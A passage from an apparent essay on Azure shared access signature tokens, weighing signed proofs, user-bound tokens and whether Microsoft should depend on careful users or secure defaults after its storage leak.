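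If a notebook prints only the token, a stranger who finds it lacks the private key needed to sign a proof. But if the researcher keeps the token and the private key in the same settings file and publishes that file, the stranger gets both. The first xAI key leaked in a file like this. Requiring a signed proof works best when the private key stays in hardware it can't be copied from, or when the program creates a new key each time it starts and never saves it.

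A program can create a key and sign every request automatically. This doesn't work for a public download link, because the lab doesn't know who will read the paper, and a reader's browser won't sign a proof when she clicks the link. Giving every reader a personal token would add work without keeping any of the models secret.

Microsoft's user-bound SAS, which is in preview, works only after a named recipient signs in. According to ellievail, the recipient may belong to another organisation if the storage account's owner allows this. It would suit the partner university that uploads results to "visionlab", because a student who copied the token from a colleague's script couldn't use it with her own login. The token expires after seven days at most, so the lab would have to keep issuing new ones.

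### Careful users or safer defaults

Microsoft's advice after its leak mostly left users to make their own tokens safe. The argument for this is that Azure can't tell what users intend. A token that can write to a whole account may be a terrible mistake in a public repository but exactly right for a backup program. Safer defaults also break things, and a company could lose access to its file shares overnight even if it had never made a token. Microsoft takes this position in its advice on attacks against storage, where it says that it has strengthened Azure's defaults but customers must still follow its recommendations.

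Wiz's criticisms of the account SAS support designing the product so that unsafe tokens are hard to create, rather than relying on advice. Advice helps only if users read it and remember it while they are trying to publish a paper.

Microsoft seems to accept much of this argument for its own systems. Its *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company has revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources, and credits "culture, accountability, and secure defaults" with creating durable security. The post doesn't mention SAS tokens, but the company clearly hasn't relied on each employee to check their own settings.

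The second view is more convincing for new storage accounts. No existing programs depend on them, although scripts that create accounts may need changes. Microsoft accepted that drawback in 2023 when it turned off anonymous access by default and let customers opt out. It could also turn off account keys by default and let owners who need them turn them on. Existing accounts are harder to change, because only their owners can find out what depends on the keys. Microsoft left existing accounts unchanged when it changed the default for anonymous access, and a similar change for account keys would not have affected the account that its researchers were already using.
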